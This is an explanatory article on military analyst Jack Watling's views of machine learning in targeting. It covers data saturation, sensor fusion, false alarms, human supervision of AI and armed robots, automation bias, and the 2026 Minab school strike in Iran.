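# Jack Watling on AI, machine learning and data processing in military targeting

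## Who is Jack Watling, and what problem does he think AI solves for armies?

Jack Watling is a military analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. He writes mainly about how armies fight on land and is best known for his studies of the war in Ukraine. Much of his work concerns data. Modern armies' cameras, radars and radio receivers together produce far more information than their staffs can read. Watling argues that machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from examples, can sort that information quickly enough for troops to act on it, but only if an army changes how its headquarters, networks and units work.

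### Career and evidence

Watling started as a journalist, contributing to outlets including Reuters, the Guardian and Foreign Policy, and wrote a doctorate on Britain's policy responses to civil war in the early twentieth century. He is now Senior Research Fellow for Applied Military Sciences at RUSI, according to his staff profile, *Dr Jack Watling*. In 2023, when his main writing on battlefield data came out, he was Senior Research Fellow for Land Warfare. According to the profile, he has worked extensively with the Ukrainian armed forces since the full-scale invasion, worked across NATO and in Iraq, Mali and Rwanda, and done research on Yemen. He also helps the British military develop concepts of operation, which describe how a force intends to fight.

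Watling's fullest technical account of data and targeting is *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a RUSI paper from July 2023 (Watling, 2023). He writes that it is based on experiments with new communications systems and on watching exercises and operations where troops used them. Such evidence is good at revealing practical problems. Watling reports, for instance, that the headquarters of Britain's 3rd Division has a terminal for Link-16, a military data link that carries information from aircraft. The division's air defenders use it, but the data rarely reaches the people who plan other strikes, which procurement documents would not show.

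Outsiders cannot check much of this because the paper does not name the trials or report measurements from them. They cannot tell how often a system failed or whether another observer would have drawn the same lesson. Some of the paper's claims about AI in Ukraine can be traced to a recording of a conference panel, but in it the command sergeant major of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was describing his own unit's work.

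Watling works closely with the people he studies. He wrote *Defence Must Ground its Data Aspirations on Tangible Deliverables* (2023) with a brigadier, Stefan Crossfield, and access like that explains how he knows what sits unused in a divisional headquarters. It also means he sometimes assesses ideas he helped to shape. His later work can be easier to check. *Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026), a study for a Ministry of Defence evaluation, sets out its dates, sources and the limits of its sample, and draws mostly on historical cases that anyone can look up.

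### The argument of *The Arms of the Future*

Watling's book *The Arms of the Future* (Bloomsbury Academic, October 2023) is about what a combined arms formation, in which infantry, armour, artillery and engineers fight together, will need in the coming decades. Frank Hoffman of the US National Defense University, who reviewed it for the Modern War Institute at West Point, quotes Watling's central complaint that armies are seeking "to retain tried and tested structures while adding new capabilities onto their platforms". By Hoffman's account, Watling thinks this is inefficient and adds cost. The 2023 paper gives the example of headquarters. Armies have replaced analogue radios with digital ones, yet an officer from the 1980s would still recognise the layout and staffing of a modern headquarters, which has simply grown as each new system arrived with its own staff.

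The first part of the book describes the battlefield where this old structure has to survive. Watling begins with the problem that large forces can no longer hide, in a passage reproduced in Rocky Mountain Navy's blog review, *Book Shelf 24-18 ~ The Arms of the Future* (2024). A modern brigade has roughly 80 to 120 tanks, 30 to 70 artillery pieces and 800 to 1,400 infantry, plus everyone who supplies and repairs them. Its units have to gather before they can fight together, and their vehicles raise dust, make noise and hold up civilian traffic as they move. An enemy operator 50 km behind his own air defences, using a radar that detects moving vehicles, would find the columns "unmissable". Days earlier, civilians would have posted photographs of the vehicles online and bought satellite images of the support area. Watling concludes that the current force can probably no longer achieve surprise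 at the operational level, which is the scale of a campaign.

That conclusion has drawn the most resistance. The blogger, reading the book in August 2024 during the first days of Ukraine's offensive into Russia's Kursk region, noted that the attack had brought out critics of the "transparent battlefield". Watling has kept to a moderate form of the idea. In The Independent's *How to fight in ‘hell’* (2025), he calls surprise "difficult", while the newspaper itself describes an unexpected attack as almost impossible. The essay *The Illusion of Transparency* raises another objection, that data about where an enemy is does not reveal what he intends. This matters a great deal to a general deciding where to place reserves, but less to a gun crew, who need the location of a vehicle and some confidence that it is hostile.

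The book's next problem is the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that radios, radars and jammers share. In Wavell Room's *#WavellReviews the Arms of the Future*, Joshua Huminski concludes from this chapter that winning the contest for the spectrum takes more than extra bandwidth. In his 2023 paper, Watling expects constant, patchy interference. He doubts either side will black out the spectrum for long, because a jammer strong enough to do so reveals its position and becomes a target for missiles. An army therefore cannot count on sending every image back to headquarters.

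In the second part of the book, Watling designs a force to suit these conditions. The part most relevant to targeting is what he calls the fires system. "Fires" is the military word for artillery, missiles and other ways of striking at a distance. According to Hoffman, the system has four components: command and control, target acquisition, lethal fires such as rockets and cannon, and non-lethal fires. The lethal weapons are layered, with long-range rocket artillery, cannon and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. Watling's reasoning, in a line Huminski quotes, is that "armies with sufficient sensors and fires can destroy those who lack them". Sending more units against such an army only adds to the casualties.

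Reviewers disagree about how much the book covers AI. RUSI's description lists artificial intelligence among the technologies it covers. Robin Smith, in *Book Review* for the Australian Army Journal, credits Watling with a detailed analysis of AI and autonomous systems, including the moral questions that arise when machines select and engage targets without human intervention. Ahmad (2025), of the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, complains that Watling doesn't mention intelligent systems guiding troops in his proposed force design. Both reviewers could be right if the book discusses AI in its survey of technologies but not in its force design, though neither quotes the book on AI. The 2023 paper is a much firmer basis for Watling's views on AI.

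Reviewers otherwise liked the book. Huminski thought it captured the lessons of Ukraine better than any work yet published, and Hoffman praised its detail but noted that it has little on unconventional war. Another reviewer, Rocky Mountain Navy, thought Watling came across as a technophile, while Smith saw him as neither a technophile nor a Luddite.

### From detection to strike

Militaries use the term "kill chain" for the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. In Watling's example, an enemy force gathers on the flank of a British company, a unit of about a hundred soldiers. Suppose a camera on one of the company's vehicles detects the force first. The camera is a sensor, meaning any device that detects objects or signals. A classifier, a machine learning program that assigns detected objects to types such as "tank" or "lorry", labels what the camera has picked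 up.

The data first stops here, because Watling wants a human operator to confirm the automatic label, and soldiers who are already exchanging fire tend not to look at screens. Once someone has confirmed it, the detection appears on a map that the whole company shares. A Wildcat helicopter flying into the area joins the company's network, collects the detection and sends it over Link-16, through other aircraft, to a fire control headquarters at a higher echelon. An echelon is a level in the military hierarchy, such as company, brigade, division or corps.

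The detection then waits again while operators at the headquarters monitor the incoming feeds and verify the software's analysis, because a second sensor may show the same vehicles somewhere else or show that they are friendly. Staff then decide whether to use one of a limited stock of munitions on the target, and whether to follow it with their own sensors or ask the Wildcat's crew to do so. An order goes out only after that. It goes to an effector, the term for whatever acts on the target, such as a gun, a missile or a jammer. After the strike, somebody has to look again to see whether it worked, and the new images join the same queue as everything else.

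Latency is the delay between collecting information and delivering it to the person or system that uses it. How much latency an army can tolerate depends on the target. Aircraft tracks need continuous updates, while slower opponents allow more time. Tollast and Watling illustrate this with Chad's war against Libya in the 1980s. The Chadians relied on coarse satellite images that arrived late, but the Libyans took even longer to redeploy, so the Chadians could still use the images to plan attacks.

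In a kill chain, a human in the loop must approve an action before the system can take it, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Watling prefers a human on the loop for most data-handling tasks, since requiring approval at every step would bring back the delay that the software was meant to remove.

He also wants to make the kill chain more flexible. Planners prefer kill chains with few links that run quickly, but a chain with few links breaks when the enemy jams one of them. In a kill web, the information can take any of several routes. If the Wildcat is not there, the company's detection might travel by laser link to a relay drone, by satellite, or more slowly by high-frequency radio.

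### Too much data, too few people

A faster link doesn't help if nobody reads the detections it carries. Watling uses the word "saturation" for when more data arrives than analysts can assess or networks can carry. He expects it to worsen because the volume of battlefield data is growing faster than the capacity to move it. Data also has what he calls a "shelf life". If a report is out of date by the time someone works out that it matters, collecting it wasted batteries and bandwidth.

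Armies traditionally dealt with this problem by adding people. Watling writes that Western forces in Afghanistan combined their data by sending hundreds of analysts to the theatre, and that brigade headquarters grew too large to risk in a major war. They could operate this way because the Taliban had no long-range missiles. Against Russia, a big headquarters full of analysts and generators is one of the easiest targets to find and one of the most valuable to hit. So armies have to split their headquarters into small, scattered groups just as the amount of material to read increases.

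Watling wants AI to solve this problem. Software near the sensor can discard most of what the sensor collects and forward only the result. Other software can prioritize messages when the network is crowded, or draft the routine products that planners need. He compares this to satellite navigation: drivers no longer need a passenger to read the map, but they still choose where to go. He expects AI to help most with basic work like this and less with complex decisions.

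This account of the constraints is persuasive, and it does not depend on any particular program being brilliant. But the paper does not measure how much time AI saves. The closest it comes is a report that XVIII Airborne Corps used satellites to spot Russian artillery preparing to fire and warned Ukrainian units within minutes. Watling gives no figure for how long the same job took without AI.

### Why owning the technology first is not enough

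Watling is wary of the claim that inventions produce sudden revolutions in war. He argues that new technologies often take about 30 years in military service to mature enough to change how armies fight. The machine gun, for example, had been in service for three decades by the Battle of the Somme in 1916. Change can come faster when several developments coincide, such as in weapons and communications, so the 30-year figure is best read as a rule of thumb.

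Watling counts the 30 years from the arrival of the internet and the mobile phone, so they were nearly over in 2023. In his account, AI is the tool that makes all this connectivity usable.

Watling thinks the advantage goes to the force that first works out how to use a technology at scale, not necessarily the one that had it first. France invented smokeless powder, hurried to exploit its lead, and ended up with the most awkward small arms of any major power. Tollast and Watling also cite 1940, when much French equipment matched or surpassed its German equivalent, but German mobile radios let tanks, aircraft and artillery work together faster than the French could coordinate a response.

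Tollast and Watling also argue in their 2026 study that advantages fade even when the enemy invents nothing, because each use shows the enemy what the technology can do. Western air power was decisive against Iraq in 1991 and much less effective against Serbia a few years later, although the aircraft had barely changed. They cite the German general Heinz Guderian, who observed that feeding new weapons to the front in small batches during the First World War gave the enemy time to adapt. An army that wants to learn how to use AI before committing to it at scale therefore has good reason to do most of that learning in exercises, where the enemy sees less of it.

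## How does machine learning speed up the finding and identifying of targets?

Machine learning speeds up targeting mainly by reducing the data that networks carry and people read. In the system Watling proposes in his 2023 paper, a classifier near the sensor turns raw images or radar returns into a short record. The network sends the most urgent records first, and software at a headquarters compares records from different sensors to identify which show the same object.

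### Saturation and battery power

Soldiers used to find targets themselves and report them by voice, which limited how much information they could share and how quickly they could update it. A modern vehicle's sensors produce data continuously.

Watling divides saturation into two forms. Analytical saturation affects people. A company commander cannot search data from the whole battlefield, even though some of it may be directly relevant to his unit's survival. Bearer network saturation affects the radio and satellite links, and Watling thinks it is inevitable if an army tries to gather all its information in one place all the time.

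An army can ease analytical saturation by sending data up to a headquarters with more computers and analysts, who pass the useful parts back down. It can also have software near the sensor pick out the kinds of data a unit is known to need. The choice depends on how quickly the data goes out of date. A bridge will be in the same place next week, so a report about it can go through headquarters. A lorry that has stopped to refuel may leave within ten minutes, before a distant headquarters has finished its analysis.

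Battery power is another limit, because soldiers on foot can carry only so many batteries, and analysing data and sending large files over long distances both drain them. Watling favours frontline networks in which every radio also relays other people's messages. If headquarters routinely pulled large files through those radios, the army would have to keep hauling fresh batteries to the front, or the radios would run down and units further along would lose their connection too.

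This limit seems to conflict with edge processing, the analysis of data on or near the sensor that collected it. Watling writes that analysis uses so much power that it "must be centralised", yet he also wants classifiers at the edge. The two positions are compatible if vehicles and aircraft, which can draw power from their engines, do the classifying while soldiers on foot exchange only small messages. This reading fits his description of automatic identification, which concerns platforms with several mounted sensors. But he gives no power figures, so it is unclear from the paper how small a device could do the classifying.

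### From an image to a short record

Edge processing produces a record containing a grid reference, a classification and the time of the detection. The classification gives the object's side and type, such as a hostile tank or a friendly infantry vehicle. The record fits into a few dozen bytes, while a single photograph can take up hundreds of thousands. Friendly units can broadcast the same kind of record about themselves at fixed intervals, so everyone on the network can see where they are.

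However, a headquarters that receives only the word "tank" cannot check the label, which is one reason it matters that an operator close to the sensor confirms the detection. The original data need not be lost, though. Watling gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which collects far more data than it can transmit in flight. Ground crew can download much of it after the aircraft lands. Data needed sooner must be sent with enough information about how and when the aircraft collected it for another system to interpret it.

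The time of detection matters because old records stay on the map, so three sightings of the same platoon over an hour can look like three platoons. Watling suggests separate map layers for current and past detections, with a way to swipe back through time. He accepts that technology can't fully solve this problem and that operators need training to read the map.

### Deciding what goes first

Even short records compete for space on a jammed or crowded network. Watling proposes agreeing priorities in advance and coding them into the "mission data files" that govern how the network runs. When a detection matches a priority, the network sends it towards the fire control headquarters by any available route and holds back other traffic if necessary. For example, the track of an incoming missile goes ahead of a routine situation report. Less urgent data can take a slower route or wait for spare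 capacity. A general's request for information may also have to wait, because rank doesn't determine priority.

The weakness is that somebody has to guess in advance what will matter in the battle. Data on an unfamiliar type of vehicle that isn't on the list could wait behind less important data. Watling partly addresses this by allowing for data to be flagged as top priority at the edge, but that only works if a person or system there recognises its importance.

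Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *EW In Land Operations*, apply the same approach to electronic warfare, the contest to detect, jam and protect radio signals. Many military radios are now small computers. While a soldier talks on one frequency, the radio can log the direction and strength of signals on others and send this data in very small packages. An army can also program the radios to flag a particular signal, record it and prioritise the recording. Specialists at a central location could then monitor a wide front without being near each transmitter.

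Wider coverage would help with a problem Ukraine had in 2022 and early 2023. Locating a transmitter works best with three listening posts, but Ukraine had the people and equipment for only two per sector, so it located transmitters less precisely. Sorting signals also matters more than it used to, because phones, satellites and other civilian devices now fill so much of the spectrum that military signals are harder to pick out.

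### How people and classifiers detect differently

Watling also expects machine learning to find things that people would miss. A person watching a sensor feed tends to notice what contrasts strongly with the background. A classifier matches data against features it has learned from examples, so it depends less on strong contrast and can detect a faint or partial return that an operator would overlook. Watling concludes that machine learning, properly applied, will significantly increase the range and accuracy of detection.

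Watling's counterexample is a person walking under a cardboard box. He takes it from a news story about US Marines who used a box to get past a robot built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A classifier trained to find people may miss the person because the box has none of the features it learned to recognise. A human observer would see a box moving across open ground and infer that someone was under it.

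The example is a bigger problem for classifiers than Watling's brief treatment suggests. A classifier can use faint returns because it relies on learned features, and the box gets past it for the same reason. An enemy who learns which features matter can try to hide or change them, sometimes very cheaply. Software set to accept weaker matches will also usually accept more wrong ones. Watling's claim of a gain in range is plausible, but he reports no measurements of it. It is safer to conclude that people and classifiers miss different things and do better together.

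Troops in Ukraine already use something like the box. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) describes Russian soldiers creeping forward in groups of two to five under thermal sheeting, which they hold away from their bodies with handles. Ukrainian units time assaults for the hours when the ground and the objects on it are at similar temperatures, so thermal cameras show little contrast. Both methods make soldiers harder to see in thermal images, so they work against a human operator as well as a classifier.

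### Combining sensors

A fire control headquarters receives satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals, reconnaissance reports and social media posts, all in different forms. Watling proposes using AI to sift each feed separately, with a team of operators monitoring each one, until every detection has a type, place and time. Other software can then compare the results, a step called sensor fusion. He likens the sifting tools to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by automating the analysis of drone video.

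King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which also recommended automating each intelligence discipline before fusing them. The short records this produces are much easier to compare than a photograph and a radio intercept. But early sifting can discard useful evidence. A weak radar return and a weak radio signal might each be too doubtful to keep, yet be convincing together.

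Watling's example of fusion follows an enemy air defence radar that changes position:

1. A satellite image shows the radar at a known location.
2. A different sensor, which detects moving vehicles, picks up a track starting from that location. It shows that something is moving but may not show what.
3. Software links the track to the image and labels the moving vehicle as the air defence radar.
4. The vehicle stops, and a new satellite image of the stopping place confirms what it is.

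The satellite can identify the radar but sees it only occasionally, so the moving-target sensor follows it between satellite images, which are needed to label the track. The last image matters because the label may end up on the wrong vehicle if two vehicles leave the same spot or the track passes through a busy town.

Some of the benefit comes from combining data, without any AI. King, a scholar of war at the University of Exeter, describes how a British Army engineer brigade helped Liverpool organise COVID testing in 2020. Test results missed people who stayed away from the test centres. Measurements of the virus in waste water included those people but covered only parts of the city. Combining the two helped the brigade find concentrations of infection without routinely using machine learning. Claims about what AI adds to targeting should therefore separate the effect of the software from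 the effect of combining data.

### False alarms

Comparing data from different sensors also reduces false alarms, which can outnumber real targets. Watling gives no error rates, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose sensors observe 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, and a classifier flags 95% of the targets and 2% of everything else. It flags 95 targets and 198 other objects, so about two in three alarms are false.

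Now suppose the headquarters acts only when a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also detects a target. The second sensor confirms about 90 of the 95 real detections (95%), but only about 4 of the 198 false ones (2%).

| Illustrative case | Real targets flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Two independent sensors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
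| Two sensors, with 50 decoys that deceive both | 90 | 54 | 63% |

Requiring the sensors to agree means missing about ten real targets instead of five, a small loss compared with the benefit of removing nearly all the false alarms. But this result depends on the sensors making their mistakes independently, so that the radar is no more likely to mislabel a tractor when the camera has mislabeled it.

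Decoys break that assumption because the enemy designs them to cause the same mistake in several sensors at once. An inflatable tank with a heater inside can look like a real tank on both an ordinary camera and a thermal one. If 50 of the objects are decoys good enough to deceive both sensors, false alarms rise from 4 to about 54. A third sensor helps only if it measures something the decoy does not imitate. Similar sensors can make the same errors even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

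A classifier's alerts become less trustworthy as targets become rarer, even if its error rate stays the same. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were targets, a single classifier would find nine or ten of them and still raise about 200 false alarms. This is a realistic concern in Ukraine, where tanks have become scarce near the front. Watling reports that Ukrainian surveillance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front line between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023.

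The arithmetic supports Watling's warning in the 2023 paper that lower echelons run a higher risk of false positives when they look beyond their line of sight, because they have fewer kinds of sensor to compare. A company with one drone is in the first row of the table, while a higher headquarters with satellites, radar and signals intelligence is more likely to be in the second. This is one reason he thinks detections should usually be fused centrally, although sending them there takes time.

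### What XVIII Airborne Corps did with AI

Watling writes that XVIII Airborne Corps warned Ukrainian units of imminent artillery fire and also used AI to recognise patterns in Russian fire and so anticipate offensives. This use of AI goes further than labelling vehicles because it helps predict the enemy's actions.

Watling's only source for this is the recording of a May 2023 panel at which the corps' own command sergeant major spoke. He does not say how many attacks the corps predicted correctly, how many it missed or how often it raised a false warning, so the example shows that the corps used AI this way but not how well it worked.

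King gives a separate, cautious account of the corps' work, because much of the process remains classified. He draws on press reports and an interview with a US Air Force general. In his reconstruction, the corps used software from the technology company Palantir to combine satellite images, intercepted messages and public posts and locate Russian headquarters far behind the front. He thinks this may have contributed to a strike in May 2022 on a headquarters near Izyum that Russia's most senior general was visiting. King supports the claim that the corps used AI to help Ukraine find targets, but he doesn't confirm that it could predict offensives.

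King argues more broadly that armies have used AI mainly to process data, not to automate weapons, which fits Watling's emphasis on sorting and fusion. He also points out that AI-enabled targeting is only as good as its data, which may be biased or corrupted by an enemy. Israel had one of the world's most data-driven armed forces in October 2023, but its sensors and intelligence networks still failed to prevent the Hamas attack. That failure is a reason to be cautious about predicting attacks from past patterns, since an enemy can prepare in an unfamiliar way.

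### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

Watling's later fieldwork provides the clearest support for his ideas about sensor fusion. In October 2025 he called constant observation of the battlefield, with feeds "fused and analysed across the force", the most transformative element of the war. Ukrainian brigades combine radio detection, microphones and radar to track aircraft and drones. They use intercepted signals to help decide where to send reconnaissance drones, much as the 2023 paper proposed. While Russian troops are still assembling, some units mine the routes they expect those troops to take.

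Watling does not separate what machine learning does in these units from what their staffs do. He also concentrated on unusually successful units and withheld their names for security. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, Watling and Reynolds call their findings from visits to Ukrainian brigades "field notes" and not an academic study. The 2025 report also relies on interviews and observation, so it deserves a similar reading.

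*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists target recognition and the analysis of drone footage among the tasks that AI significantly improves. It puts the human labour replaced at 99%, but it is unclear whether this figure covers footage or only the analysis of sound and text. It also finds that these systems typically do not handle the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target by themselves.

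Finding targets faster may not lead to many more strikes, however. Watling observed that Ukrainian drone operators could see far more targets than they could hit. They were short of suitable weapons, so a better classifier would mainly help them choose what to attack first. He also told Forces News, in *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield*, that drones need to work with other capabilities. In *Mass Precision Strike*, Bronk and Watling (2024) likewise treat drones as part of a larger "complex" that an army has to design as a whole.

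Jamming can also make a weapon miss a correctly identified target. When Ukraine first used Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, 70% of rounds hit their target, according to Watling and Sylvia. Most of the misses came from people reporting the wrong coordinates, an error that automatic records might reduce. By August 2023 Russian electronic warfare had cut the hit rate to 6%, a problem that faster detection could not fix.

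Jamming interrupts drone video too, but Watling and Sylvia found that Russian and Ukrainian forces often reduce their jamming for a time so that their own commanders can see drone feeds. Both sides also operate their drones on similar frequencies, so it is hard for either to jam the other without losing its own video.

Recognition software on the drone can make it less dependent on the video link. In 2025, Watling reported on a related technology, "pixel lock", which keeps a drone aimed at a chosen part of the image during its final approach. An experienced Ukrainian officer told him that it made drones much less effective against most targets, and that his pilots would not use it while they still had video. It was useful against air defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. Because pixel lock follows an object that a person has already chosen,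 this evidence is more relevant to automated tracking than to a classifier's ability to identify a target.

Automated recognition can now do more in the war than Watling described in 2025. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a July commentary from a Singapore research institute, reports that Ukraine has deployed semi-autonomous, AI-enabled drones on a large scale against Russian supply convoys since late 2025. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, cites a Ukrainian drone specialist who found that new versions of two Russian strike drones use onboard AI to recognise targets and guide themselves to them. These deployments do not contradict what the pilots told Watling, because lorries on a road may suit such software better than soldiers under thermal sheeting.

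## How much human judgment does Watling want before a strike?

Watling wants people to supervise most military AI without approving each action, but he does not propose letting software launch strikes unsupervised. In the system he described in a 2023 paper, people still confirm what the sensors have found, check the software's conclusions and choose the targets. He is less clear about how much of this work an army could hand over later, and an article he wrote in 2024 about armed robots goes further than the paper.

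### What people do in the 2023 design

Watling calls two common demands on military AI unrealistic. One is that users should understand how a program reached its answer, which he says would take too much training. The other is that a human should be in the loop, but he says waiting for a person's approval "defeats the whole purpose" of using AI to save time. He thinks this would be unworkable "most of the time", so people should usually watch the system and step in when something looks wrong. He adds that some processes need human judgment but doesn't name them.

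Most of the tasks he has in mind are far removed from firing a weapon. He lists planning routes, drafting staff work, deciding which data the network sends first and combining data from sensors, but not approving a strike. Combining sensor data comes closest, since it may classify a particular vehicle as an enemy radar.

Elsewhere in the paper, he gives people more to do than his general remarks suggest:

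| Task | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data | Picks the route and the order | Set priorities beforehand and watch for faults |
| Labelling a detection | Suggests a type | An operator confirms it before the unit shares it |
| Combining detections | Matches type, place and time | Teams monitor each feed and verify the conclusions |
| Planning | Drafts options | A planner picks one and may change it |
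| Close-support artillery | Clears the request and sends it to the guns | A battalion asks for fire |
| Other strikes | Supplies a map of detections | Headquarters staff choose targets and weapons |

The operator who confirms a label is a human in the loop, because the software cannot share its identification until that person agrees. Watling doesn't explain why this task differs from the others. It is probably because a wrong label appears on everyone's map and may lead someone to fire on the mislabelled object, whereas a badly routed message only arrives late.

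Watling comes closest to removing approval from a strike in the case of close-support artillery. If an army has assigned guns to a battalion, he thinks the headquarters could clear the battalion's requests automatically. This would remove the second approval, but someone in the battalion would still have chosen a target and asked for fire. He says automatic clearance should not be the normal route, partly because a battalion has fewer sensors to catch a false alarm.

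Watling's design moves data with little human approval but keeps people involved when a detection becomes an identification and when an identification becomes a target. He defends this on practical grounds and doesn't say whether people should keep those roles if software becomes more accurate than they are.

### Armed robots

Watling applies similar reasoning to weapons in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024), which describes an infantry squad with a small tracked robot that carries a machine gun. In tests, such robots have provided more accurate and responsive covering fire than a human gunner. He still wants a person to supervise the robot, on the loop "but not in it", because robots are bad at judging context. He has watched unsupervised robots keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate. In trials on Salisbury Plain and in the United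 States, he also saw autonomous vehicles drive onto ground too soft to hold them.

A robot stuck at a gate delays the squad, while one that keeps firing at a dead target wastes ammunition and reveals its position. If the target is a wounded soldier who can no longer fight, the laws of war also forbid the attack. A supervisor can stop a robot that fires for too long, but can't undo the first burst if the robot has picked the wrong target. Supervision on the loop works best for mistakes that develop slowly enough for someone to interrupt them.

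Watling thinks two people could oversee the engagements of a whole platoon of robots armed with anti-tank missiles. "Oversee" could mean approving each launch or only watching. If they only watched, several attacks at once could easily overwhelm them. An anti-tank screen is also a favourable example, because the robots wait in positions their army has chosen and their targets are rarely civilian. It doesn't show that Watling would be as confident about a street fight.

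### When soldiers should trust the software

Watling worries mainly that soldiers will trust AI too little to benefit from it. He acknowledges that they have good reasons for doubt, since a mistake can have grave consequences and poor connections may leave the software working from incomplete data.

Watling thinks users can come to trust a tool if it has a narrow purpose and produces results they can judge. They don't need to know how it reached an answer if they can see whether the answer was right. Seeing an occasional mistake can even reassure them, because it shows them that they would notice one. Users also need training in which problems a tool suits. In 2023, for example, he considered ChatGPT very useful for some tasks and highly misleading for others.

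He also wants tools to degrade gracefully, losing performance gradually and visibly when data or connections fail. If jamming cuts a company off from the network and the map on its commander's tablet stops updating, the commander may carry on as if the map were current. Watling wants the system to show that the connection has gone, so that the commander knows this before running into enemy troops missing from the map. Old detections can also make the enemy look stronger than it is. These map errors are Watling's prediction, unlike the robots' mistakes, which he saw himself.

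A program can warn its user about a lost connection fairly easily, but it is much harder to make it warn that it has misinterpreted an image. A classifier that was not trained to recognise a certain vehicle may give it the wrong label with high confidence, even with a perfect image and a working link. Graceful degradation does little about this kind of error, so the operator who confirms the label matters more than Watling's remarks about efficiency imply.

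### A wrong route and a wrong target

To show that people can trust AI, Watling asks how often anyone checks whether Citymapper, a route-planning app, has found the best route. Few people do. They may never learn that another route was five minutes faster, but they soon notice if the app sends them down a closed road. Each journey is a small test of the app, and most failures do little harm.

The software's users learn much less from a strike. Suppose the software labels a farmer's lorry as an ammunition lorry and a missile destroys it. The drone video shows a burning lorry, just as it would if the label had been right. Staff may record a success and so trust the software more because of its mistake. They also hear little about real targets that the software overlooked.

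Some errors become known quickly. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) quotes a British defence official who says social media now provides instant damage assessment. This is more likely to happen after a strike in a town than after one on a lorry in open country.

Watling's strongest reply would be that an army can test the software before relying on it for strikes. In exercises, the organisers know what every vehicle is, so they could check the software's labels. In the field, friendly vehicles broadcast their positions, so staff could check the labels against those vehicles every day. A second sensor can sometimes show whether a label is right before anyone fires, as the satellite image does in his example of the moving air defence radar. He could also point out that human observers make mistakes that nobody discovers, so the fair comparison is between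 people using the software and people working without it.

This reply justifies a good deal of trust in the software when it is identifying tanks or radars. The reply is weaker where civilians are present or the enemy is adapting, because an army can't learn from friendly tanks how a classifier will treat a school bus or a new decoy. An army would also need to investigate a sample of its strikes afterwards, including those that looked successful.

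Tollast and colleagues say armed forces should ideally make such assessments, but found little detailed public data on whether recent digital targeting included enough checks. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Watling asks military staff to judge the software by its results, which they cannot do if their military doesn't record its mistakes.

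### Automation bias

People can also trust software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. Watling tells troops to treat the network as an aid and not a "crutch", and says they cannot wholly trust its map. But he spends more time on how to build trust than on how to limit it.

A person on the loop is especially exposed to this bias because they step in only if they notice that something looks wrong. Requiring approval does not remove the problem, because a reviewer who has accepted a hundred good suggestions has little reason to look hard at the next one, especially with hundreds more waiting.

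Several observers raised this concern about the 2026 war with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, warning that reviewers may trust the software too readily and stop checking its suggestions. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) recommends that militaries write rules against over-reliance. In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

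These expert warnings don't measure how often reviewers missed an error. An army could measure that by slipping known mistakes into the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. This test would suit Watling's approach because it would judge the reviewers and the software together by their results.

Watling cites earlier criticism of the "human in the loop" by the philosopher Jovana Davidovic. Her *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) argues that people can control AI in several ways and that policies need to distinguish between these ways. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) quotes her as saying that governance requires being explicit about why humans are involved and what kind of involvement is wanted.

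In Watling's system, for example, an operator confirming a label needs to see the original image. Someone judging the risk to civilians needs recent information about who uses the surrounding buildings. An officer deciding whether a target is worth a missile needs to know how many missiles are left. A record that "a human approved the strike" doesn't show whether anyone made any of these judgments.

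### Iran and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. He also said AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, according to RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli.

US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia, describes AI tools on the platform that classify objects, match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm. Press reports say these tools included Anthropic's language model Claude. US officials confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). Palantir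 maintains that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

On the first day, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, say it killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. Other counts are higher. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gives at least 175 deaths and cites the investigative group Bellingcat, which identified the missile as a US Tomahawk. By mid-July, the Pentagon had still made no official statement.

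The school had once belonged to a neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that Google Earth images showed a clinic and an outdoor play area nearby as early as 2017. According to Oktenli, preliminary findings from the US military's investigation indicate that the targeting data was about nine years out of date. How much AI contributed to the mistake remains unclear.

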